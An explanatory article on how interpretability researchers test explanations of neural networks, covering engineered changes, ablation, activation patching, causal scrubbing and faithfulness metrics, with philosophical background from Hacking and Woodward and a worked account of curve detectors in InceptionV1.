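# Testing an interpretability explanation by engineering a change

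## What it means to test an explanation by building a change

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes down the steps by which a finished network completes a sentence or adds two numbers. Researchers have to work out those steps from the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the numbers that pass through it on a particular input). Their explanations are hard to check because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. If an explanation is right, though, someone should be able to use it to change the network, or the way it trains, and predict what will happen. The engineering test judges an explanation by whether such a change has the predicted effect.

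### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the token that comes next. It begins by looking up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. If x is the vector at one position, a typical layer does the following (leaving out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range):

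x ← x + the outputs of the attention heads

x ← x + the output of the MLP layer

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies x by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each position. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Finally, it adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A head that puts a weight of 0.95 on one earlier token is in effect copying something from that token, while a head that spreads its weight evenly computes an average of the values.

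The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies x by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as setting negative ones to zero. It then multiplies the list by another matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns x into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is token i's logit. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

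Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss doesn't measure how the network reaches its answer, so researchers have to work out the mechanism themselves.

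Every part of the network adds its output to the same stream, so the logits are, apart from the rescaling, a sum of the parts' contributions. A researcher can remove one contribution or add a new one, and run the rest of the network as before.

### What an explanation claims

In an invented example, a small model trained on computer code reliably closes each bracket with one of the same type, square or round. A researcher proposes that an attention head in layer 3 attends to the last bracket still open and copies that bracket's type into the residual stream as a direction. Under this explanation, a later MLP layer uses that direction to raise the logit of the matching closing bracket.

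This short account contains several claims. One is a localization claim, that the layer-3 head and the MLP layer carry the behaviour. Another is about representation, that a certain direction stands for the bracket type. The account also assigns each part an operation and orders the operations, and only all of these claims together describe a mechanism. Any one of them could be right while another is wrong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish such claims because each needs its own evidence. A probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from the activations, may recover the bracket type even if the network does not use it. Removing the head may break the behaviour without showing what the head does.

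*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what the parts do, then test the descriptions. The engineering test belongs to the last step. So do ablation, which removes a component to see what the network can no longer do, and causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should not matter.

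### The changes a researcher can build

In the bracket case, the researcher could do any of these:

- Rebuild a part by hand. Write the weights of the layer-3 head from the description alone, put them in place of the trained ones, and see whether the model still closes its brackets.
- Edit the weights. If the MLP layer links the "square" direction to the closing square bracket, altering that link should make the model close square brackets wrongly and leave round ones alone.
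- Steer the activations. Adding the "square" direction while the model runs should produce a closing square bracket where the text has a round one open.
- Add a loss. If another model fails at brackets because it never stores the bracket type, an extra training term that rewards storing it should cure the failure.
- Alter the architecture. If a still smaller model fails because it has no way to carry the type forward, building in such a path should let it learn.

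Rebuilding, editing and steering act on the network that the explanation is about. Training with a new loss or a new architecture produces a different network, which may solve the task in a way the researcher never thought of. Even if the retrained model closes brackets correctly, the researcher still has to check whether it stores the bracket type in the predicted place.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how precise the prediction can be. Someone who understands how a language model sorts a list should be able to find the component that compares items and intervene on it so that only two chosen items swap places in the output.

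### When a success counts as evidence

Networks are forgiving, and many changes improve them for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's theory. A pass is good evidence when it meets four conditions:

1. The change follows from the explanation, so that a person who rejected the explanation would have had little reason to try it.
2. The researcher predicts the effect before making the change.
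3. Matched controls fail. These are changes of the same kind and size that lack the explanation's content.
4. Rival explanations predict something else.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what is at stake:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

When a change succeeds, the odds that the explanation is true are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of success if the explanation is true divided by the probability of success if it is false. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds, and the change would succeed with probability 0.9 if the explanation is true and 0.6 if it is false. A success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises belief from 50% to 60%. If the change would succeed only 5% of the time under a false explanation, a success multiplies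 the odds by 18 and raises belief to about 95%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 in the first case and 0.1/0.95 in the second.

| Test | Success if true | Success if false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Sharp | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| Sharp, but hard to build | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

In the loose test, a failure should change our belief more than a success. The change had a good chance of working even if the explanation were false, but a failure is four times as likely if the explanation is false than if it is true. In the sharp test, both outcomes are informative, but a failure is strong evidence only because we assume a true explanation would lead to a working change with probability 0.9. Often we can't be that sure, because hand-written weights may contain a mistake or an extra loss may need a setting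 that nobody tried. In the bottom row of the table, even a true explanation yields a working change only 40% of the time, so a success is still strong evidence for the explanation, but a failure is only weak evidence against it.

The four conditions mostly serve to make success less likely if the explanation is false. A change that anyone would have tried, such as training for longer, is about as likely to work whether the explanation is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its success barely changes our belief in the explanation.

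Predicting the effect beforehand guards against reporting only lucky successes. Suppose a researcher with a false explanation tries twenty independent changes, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, and reports the one that worked. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if a true explanation would have been certain to produce a success among the twenty, the reported success raises belief in the explanation only from 50% to about 61%. Laboratory scientists also rely on prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of someone who injects fluid into a cell under a microscope and expects to see it change shape. Seeing the predicted change is a reason to trust both the microscope and the observation.

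Controls let a researcher estimate, rather than guess, how likely a change is to succeed if the explanation is false. For steering, an obvious control is a random vector of the same length. For an added loss, it is an equally strong loss on an irrelevant quantity. If half of the random vectors also flip the bracket, the chance of success under a false explanation is about one half.

Random controls do not, however, rule out a rival explanation that is nearly right. An explanation can be false in many ways, and the chance of success if it is false is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. If a single rival holds two thirds of that weight and makes success 90% likely, the average cannot drop below 60%, however many random controls fail. Repeating the test does not help much either. Seven independent loose successes would provide about as much evidence as one sharp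 success, but successes that the same rival predicts are not independent of one another, and they do not rule that rival out.

A change helps to decide between rival explanations if they predict different results for it. In the bracket case, a rival explanation might be that the layer-3 head marks only where the open bracket is, and a later head retrieves its type. Removing the layer-3 head should break the behaviour under either explanation. Replacing that head's output with its output from a text that has a square bracket in the same place should change the closing bracket to a square one if the original explanation is right, and have no effect if the rival is right.

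Hu and colleagues model this kind of test on a neuroscience experiment. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain fire in a pattern that predicts the movement. The pattern might depend on activity within one side, each side might keep its own copy, or the sides might depend on each other. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, which disrupted the pattern, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The disruption alone would have fit any of the three explanations. The recovery after silencing one side, but not both, suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and can restore each other.

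### Hacking's electrons and Woodward's springs

The idea that building is a kind of proof is older than the study of neural networks. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ian Hacking applied it to whether things nobody can see, such as electrons, really exist. A friend had told him about an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real" (quoted in Sankey, 2012, *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*). More generally, he wrote that "engineering, not theorizing, is the proof of scientific realism about entities" (quoted in Sidzińska, *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*).

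Hacking deliberately made this a claim about entities, not theories. One of Hacking's examples was an electron gun called PEGGY II, which Hacking wrote would keep working even if the physics of the day needed radical revision. Miller explains in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that, besides the electron's existence, the experimenter may believe only a modest set of "home truths" about its causal properties, such as its mass and charge. By the same standard, a researcher who can steer a model along a direction has good reason to think that the direction has causal power, but much less reason to accept a full account of how the model uses it. Even the existence claim is disputed. Sidzińska lists the objection that scientists sometimes manipulate things that are not real. For instance, engineers move "holes" around a semiconductor as though they were positive particles, but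 a hole is the absence of an electron.

Hacking also denied that his argument relied on testing a hypothesis and believing it because it passed. He held that experimenters already take electrons for granted when they design the machine. Sankey replies that the argument works only as an inference from success, in which the existence of electrons is the best explanation of why the instruments do what they should. Sankey's reading seems to fit interpretability better, since researchers can rarely take the explanations they are testing for granted.

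On this reading, Hacking's argument is related to the "no miracles" argument, Hilary Putnam's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts Putnam's argument to networks, as a reason to regard the entities in an explanation as real. The argument rests on the claim that success is very unlikely if the explanation is false. In the classic reply, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed many past theories that were successful but false. Whether success would be a miracle therefore has to be worked out for each case, and the four conditions are a way to do that.

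The philosopher Jim Woodward's account of explanation gives a reason to connect explanation with change. In his view, explaining something means showing how it would have been different if the things it depends on had been different, which answers what Woodward (1997) calls "what if things had been different" questions. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because the outcome would have been the same without them. The change must be an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes as a manipulation of the cause that alters the effect, if at all, only through the cause. An edit that improves a network by some other route does not qualify, and matched controls are meant to catch such edits.

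Woodward's account also allows for explanations that hold only within a limited range. A spring stretched by a distance X pulls back with a force F = −kX. Stretching it too far breaks it, but the formula is still true for smaller stretches. Similarly, a failed edit can mean that the explanation holds over a narrower range than its author supposed. To check this, the researcher has to try smaller changes too.

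### Whether an explanation is useful and whether it is true

Writers on interpretability often judge explanations by their usefulness. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, proposed an engineer's standard, under which interpretations are good to the extent that they are useful. Under this standard, the idea that a neuron detects dogs remains a hypothesis until someone does something useful with that idea.

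Casper illustrated the standard with a story based on a real failure. In 2015 users found that a Google image classifier was labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the story, a researcher named Alice studies the network at great length, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed mechanism with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as Alice's account suggests, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and has the model retrained on a more representative set, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

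Casper concludes that a method deserves no extra credit for being mechanistic, which is hard to fault as advice on fixing classifiers. But Bob's success and Alice's failure are evidence about different explanations. Bob's fix supports the claim that gaps in the data caused the errors. It would have worked whichever neurons were responsible, so it doesn't test any account of the mechanism. Alice's edit did test her account, and the bad result counts against it. How heavily it counts depends on how sure we are that a correct account would have led to a clean edit. Even if Alice had been right in every detail, Bob's method might still have taken less work and been safer. Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla, which removed the error without explaining it.

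Orgad and colleagues have since turned the engineer's standard into a set of criteria. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they grade it on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, ranging from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action helps. Early work that described MLP layers as key-value stores scores low on both because it recommended no specific action, but later methods that used this description to edit models score high on both. Orgad and colleagues don't require every project to have immediate practical use, and they accept that exploratory work has value of its own.

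They also hold that a working application is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artifact of the analysis. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the application is to work if the explanation is true than if it is false. High concreteness helps, because a vague proposal cannot fail in an informative way. High validation may not help, because a false explanation could also have led to a large, carefully measured benefit.

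The two questions also call for different comparisons. To find out whether an explanation is useful, one compares the change with a baseline, a simpler method for reaching the same goal without the explanation. Orgad and colleagues suggest prompting or ordinary fine-tuning. To find out whether the explanation is true, one compares the change with a matched control, such as the random direction or the irrelevant loss. A steering method can lose to a well-written prompt and still beat every random direction, which makes it a poor tool but gives its explanation some support. If it beats the prompt but does no better than a random direction, an engineer might still find it useful but would learn nothing about the network from its success.

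## Ablation tests and causal scrubbing, and what they leave untested

Most of the evidence for explanations of language models comes from tests that leave the weights unchanged. The researcher disturbs some activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The usual example is a circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

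The task, indirect object identification, is to continue sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small's accuracy is about 80%. The proposed circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Name-mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and S-inhibition heads keep them from copying the subject, John.

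### Three ways to remove a head

To find out whether a head matters, a researcher has to put something in place of its output. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on some other input, picked at random.

The choice of ablation matters because each tests a slightly different claim. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers depend on that constant. Zeroing the head may severely damage the network's performance, while the other two ablations will barely change it. The head is necessary, but its output carries no information about who got the drink.

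*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, favours resampling for this reason. Researchers who call a head unimportant usually mean that its output holds no information relevant to the task. Resampling removes any such information while keeping the output within its normal range. A zero or a mean may be a value that the head never produces, and training gave the later layers no particular way to handle it. Resampling doesn't avoid this problem entirely, since a head's output from one sentence may clash with what the rest of the network computed from another.

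With any of the three, if the explanation is right, removing the parts it names should hurt performance and removing the rest should not. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier write-up of the same method, that this test suits claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

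### Activation patching and faithfulness

Activation patching gets closer to the information. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, in which John gives Mary the drink, and on a corrupted one, in which Mary gives it to John. During a second run on the corrupted prompt, the researcher copies in the activations of chosen heads from the clean run. If g is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the patch recovers this share of the clean behaviour:

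recovery = (g patched − g corrupted) ÷ (g clean − g corrupted)

If g is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −3 to 2 recovers 5/6 of the difference. The prompts differ only in who gives the drink, so a patch with a large effect must carry information about the giver.

To score a whole circuit, researchers usually do the reverse, ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring what is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

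f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the full one.

A faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference, such as the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task. A circuit without those heads might do the task better than the full model and so describe the model less accurately.

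Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two measures, each computed over circuits of many sizes. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger when the circuits include the parts that help. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model, in either direction, so only this measure is suited to testing whether an explanation is true.

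Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it includes every part that contributes to the task, and minimal, meaning that it includes no unnecessary parts. The results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20% of their connections and still approximate the full model about as well as before.

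### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing tests what each part represents, and it tests the whole explanation at once. The researcher first writes the explanation as two graphs and a correspondence between them. The first graph, G, represents the network's actual computation, and the researcher may rearrange it as long as it gives the same output on every input. The second graph, I, is the interpretation. It is smaller, and its nodes compute things a person can name. The correspondence matches each node of I to a node of G.

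In Redwood Research's illustration, the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B computes whether the second is, and part D computes whether either is true. A further part, C, supposedly doesn't matter, and neither does the third number. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

- On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because both lists start with a number greater than 3.
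- The researcher may replace C's activation with the one from any input at all.

The algorithm makes every permitted swap together:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its label.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that the hypothesis names, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on the value that I computes there.
3. For the unnamed parts that feed into the same node, draw one random input with no restriction.
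4. Repeat this for everything further upstream, until it reaches the raw inputs.
5. Run the network on this patchwork of activations and compute the loss against the reference label.
6. Average the loss over many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, none of this should matter, and the loss should stay where it was. Redwood Research reports the result as a share of the loss recovered:

recovered = (L baseline − L scrubbed) ÷ (L baseline − L original)

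The baseline is the loss when the relevant information is gone, for instance after shuffling the labels.

An invented network with two units shows how scrubbing differs from zero ablation. Both units copy the same bit x, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the network outputs the larger of the two, so the output always equals x. Zeroing either unit alone changes nothing, because max(x, 0) = x. Zero ablation would therefore seem to confirm equally well that only the first unit matters or that only the second does.

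To scrub the claim that only the first unit matters, the researcher gives the second unit a bit x′ from a random other input. The output is now max(x, x′), which is wrong a quarter of the time, when x = 0 and x′ = 1. Shuffled labels would be wrong half the time and the original network never is, so the claim recovers (½ − ¼) ÷ ½, or 50%. The accurate hypothesis, that both units carry x, permits swaps only between inputs with the same bit, and it recovers 100%. Mean ablation sets the second unit to ½, so the output is ½ whenever x = 0, a value the intact network never produces.

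### Results on brackets and induction

Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classified 99.99% of the test strings correctly. The researchers had already worked out by hand an explanation in which two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

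The claim about which heads pass these results to the output recovered 93% of the loss. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information lowered this to 88%, adding an account of the third head instead lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%.

An earlier version of the claim left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%, so no one could have told from that number alone that a step was missing. The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. It is measured from the loss with shuffled labels, which is high (4.30) because the network is so confident. At 72% recovered, the loss is 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always guessing that a string has a 26% chance of being balanced. The scrubbed network does better on accuracy, with 82% right against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The explanation therefore captures something real,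 but how much depends on the measure used.

The other subject was induction, in which a model completes a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In a two-layer attention-only model, the loss on suitable text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers resampled the induction heads' outputs. The recovered share is measured against this gap of 0.053. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives the scores for five successive hypotheses about the inputs to those heads, first for the query, key and value separately and then for all three together.

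| Hypothesis about the inputs to the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account: one previous-token head supplies the key, token embeddings the rest | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
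| Three of those heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Each part of the textbook account looked tolerable alone, but together they recovered only about a third of the effect. The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one above it, despite its lower score, because it is more specific about what the heads do. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so the test is unlikely to lower its score. At the extreme, the claim that everything matters permits no informative swap and recovers 100%. A recovered share can therefore be interpreted only alongside the hypothesis tested. The 72% on brackets also cannot be compared with the 86% on induction, because they are shares of different gaps.

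One member of the team later admitted misjudging this, writing "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A figure like 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but with lower figures it was unclear whether the explanations were mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to use.

### Backup heads and dormant pathways

Real models can have the same problem as the two-unit network. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when researchers remove the name-mover heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, describes a more general version, in which removing one set of heads makes others more important. A head's direct contribution to the output can therefore differ considerably from the damage done by ablating it.

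According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, self-repair is noisy and incomplete, and it happens even when only a single head is removed. Perhaps 30% of it comes from the rescaling step before the output. That step divides the residual stream by its own size, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, everything left in it gets larger. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote, and have less to erase once a component is gone.

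In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described a problem with patching a single direction instead of a head's whole output. The patch can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers (a, b). On normal inputs, a is 1 when the answer is Mary and 0 when it is John, but later layers don't use a. They do use b, and a higher b favours Mary, but b is always 0 on these inputs. The model computes the answer in some other way.

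A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, in which a and b rise together, from a Mary sentence (1, 0) into a John sentence (0, 0). This moves the activation to (½, ½), and because b is now ½, the model favours Mary. The patch has carried information from a, which nothing reads, into b, which otherwise never varies, so the result wrongly suggests that the diagonal direction stores the answer. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0) and has no effect. When a small patch works and a larger patch that contains it doesn't, something is wrong with the interpretation.

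Faithfulness scores have a related weakness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found them highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. They argue that this happens because the ablation partly determines the task. If the alternative sentence swaps the roles of John and Mary, the circuit has to tell the two apart. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to prefer Mary to some third person, which is easier and may need fewer parts.

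### Hypotheses that scrubbing cannot tell apart

Scrubbing scores also depend on the dataset. If two features always occur together in it, they permit the same swaps, and a researcher who mistakes one for the other will get the same score. Redwood Research also warns about components that suppress a heuristic, such as the negative name-mover heads. On a dataset where the heuristic is always right, these components only hurt performance, and a hypothesis that ignores them can look more complete than it is.

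*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small hand-made programs whose workings were known. Scrubbing often did well. For example, when a program added four digits in a certain order, the score fell as the proposed order differed more from the real one. But scrubbing could not distinguish between two procedures that always give the same result for the same input. If part of a network sorts a list, the claim that it sorts will pass, but the researcher won't learn which sorting algorithm it uses.

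Causal scrubbing also passed a false hypothesis. A program was meant to add up a list whose last entry was either 1 or −1, but its total was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last entry. Scrubbing replaced that entry with the last entry of another randomly chosen list. A quarter of the time this cancelled the error, a quarter of the time it doubled the error to 4, and otherwise it made no difference. The average error stayed at exactly 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100%. Checking the error on each list separately would have shown that the hypothesis was false. Cancellation is more likely in networks that make many mistakes, so scrubbing results need care when the model gets one name in five wrong.

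### MIB and Certified Interventional Fidelity

MIB tried to replace researchers' separate scoring methods with a common one. It covers four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic, with fixed alternative inputs for each. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, random circuits differed from the full model's behaviour by an average of 0.75, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Circuits found with a fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 when the method used alternative inputs and 0.28 when it used mean ablation. As Mueller and colleagues note, the scoring also used alternative inputs, so it favoured circuits found in the same way.

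They also trained a model to do the name task through a circuit they had designed, so that they could compare each method's results with the correct answer. On this model, mean ablation did slightly better than alternative inputs, reversing the earlier order. The chance of ranking a connection inside the circuit above one outside it was 0.78 with mean ablation and 0.73 with alternative inputs. Patching every connection exactly, one at a time, had given the best score on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but on the model with the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that the effect of removing connections one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing several. This is one small model, but it is the only one in the benchmark whose correct circuit was known.

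The benchmark's other half tests claims about what the activations represent. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the activations thought to hold the carry with those from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method at its best layer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer 66% of the time. No method beat chance on the smaller Gemma 2. A similar test for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question succeeded more than 90% of the time in both models. Features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of rarely active features, did no better than ordinary neurons.

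*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses another gap. Researchers often report one number from a few thousand runs, after checking the results as they came in and choosing when to stop. Asiaee's method gives a range for the true average that remains valid however often the researcher checks. For circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, patching recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour on the name task, with a margin of about half a percentage point after 2,000 runs.

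The three-head circuit, which contains only name-mover heads, scored 96.4%. The patch uses these heads' outputs on the clean prompt, which already include the results of everything the earlier heads did. The high recovery therefore shows that the answer passes through the three heads, but not that the other 23 heads in the 26-head account are unnecessary. Recovery would be just as high if the explanation of those 23 heads were wrong.

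Asiaee also measured how much the result depends on the severity of the test, using a network that reads handwritten digits and a version of it with one layer compressed from 512 units to 256. The two agreed 98.4% of the time when the test swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, and 55.9% of the time when the probability was 50%. The statistics were sound in both cases but, as Asiaee acknowledges, the method guarantees the estimate of a chosen score, which may be a poor measure of whether the explanation is true.

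### Compared with the engineering test

Ablation and scrubbing test whether a description fits one trained network on one set of inputs. They are good at finding omissions. If an explanation leaves out a route by which information reaches the output, scrubbing will usually replace the information on that route with information from other inputs, and the loss will rise. An engineering test can easily miss such an omission because it tests only the part of the explanation that the change depends on. For example, editing the name-mover heads so that GPT-2 Small answers "John" confirms something about those heads, but the edit would work whatever the S-inhibition heads do.

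The engineering test does better when an explanation has consequences outside the dataset. Suppose a rival hypothesis for the two-unit network is that the output is the smaller of the two units. Both units always carry the same bit, so the two hypotheses imply the same output for every input and permit the same swaps. But suppose an engineer wants an override that turns the output on regardless of x. Fixing one unit at 1 is enough if the output is the larger unit, but does nothing if it is the smaller. The table shows how often the output would differ from x in each case.

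| Intervention | Output is the larger unit | Output is the smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub "both units carry x" | 0% | 0% |
| Scrub "only the first unit matters" | 25% | 25% |
| Set the second unit to 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Fix the second unit at 1 | 50% | 0% |

Zero ablation separates the hypotheses as well as the override does, because both put the units in a state that never occurs naturally. Redwood Research objects to zero ablation for this reason. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain how the network handles its usual inputs, but weaker if someone plans to change the network. An edited network will often be in unusual states, and the explanation has to hold there too.

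Causal scrubbing cannot fully test an explanation of why a network never learned something, because such an explanation is partly about training. Researchers can test that part by training another network without the supposed obstacle, but not by swapping activations in the finished network. Scrubbing also needs inputs that match on the relevant feature, and a dataset may contain only one text with a given first name and surname in given positions. Researchers can write new texts, whether they are scrubbing or engineering a change.

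A large loss under causal scrubbing is strong evidence against a hypothesis, because the swaps a true hypothesis permits should be harmless. A failed engineering test is often weaker evidence, because poor implementation could also explain the failure. Successes can mislead too. A hypothesis can pass scrubbing because it is vague or because errors cancel out, and an engineering change can succeed because it would have helped whether or not the explanation was right. Patching and steering can both mislead by activating a dormant pathway, which changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use that pathway.

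Redwood Research's own experience led some of its members towards practical tests. One proposed using scrubbing scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, came to think that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and now advises researchers who work with model internals to measure success by practical tasks rather than by faithfulness scores. That is sensible advice for choosing tools, but a practical success need not support any account of the mechanism, as in the story of Bob and the image classifier.

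## Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

By 2020, a team at OpenAI had tested an explanation of part of an image classifier by rewriting that part from scratch. The classifier was InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. The team found neurons in it that detect curves and worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors. Chris Olah, who led the work, then wrote a program that produced a new curve-detecting network. The team published its results in the online journal Distill.

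### What the neurons respond to

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, not a transformer. Each neuron reads a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same neuron at every position in the image:

output = max(0, bias + the sum of weight × input over the patch)

With a positive weight, activity at that place in the patch excites the neuron. With a negative weight, it inhibits the neuron.

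Ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b are curve detectors. Each prefers curves of one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives several kinds of evidence for this description. Images generated to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible contained curves. Photographs that strongly excited a neuron had a curve in the expected orientation, and when the researchers rotated them, that neuron's response gradually faded and the next neuron in the family began to fire. Drawn curves also excited the neurons, sometimes to 24 standard deviations above their average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect.

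These tests establish what the neurons respond to. They leave open how the network computes the response.

### Reading the construction from the weights

According to the team, the first layers detect edges at various angles. The next layers combine edges into lines, and lines into small, crude curves. Finally, mixed3b combines lines and crude curves into the full curve detectors. Each step detects a larger shape by looking for simpler ones along its tangent. Olah and colleagues found that the 5 × 5 grid of weights between a crude curve detector and a full one of the same orientation had strong positive weights in the shape of the curve. The weights from crude detectors of the opposite orientation were negative at every point along the curve.

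An invented detector for arches (∩) shows why this works. Its inputs are detectors for rising, level and falling lines on the left, in the middle and on the right. It adds 1 each for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It subtracts 1 each for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. With a bias of −1, an arch gives 3 − 1 = 2. A level line gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a cup (∪) gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the neuron turns into 0.

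Rotating the whole pattern gives a detector for another orientation. The weights in InceptionV1 also rotate with orientation, so understanding one curve detector is more or less enough to understand all ten. Many of the edge and line detectors below them also come in rotated copies. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but this symmetry reduces what needs explaining roughly fiftyfold.

### The hand-written network

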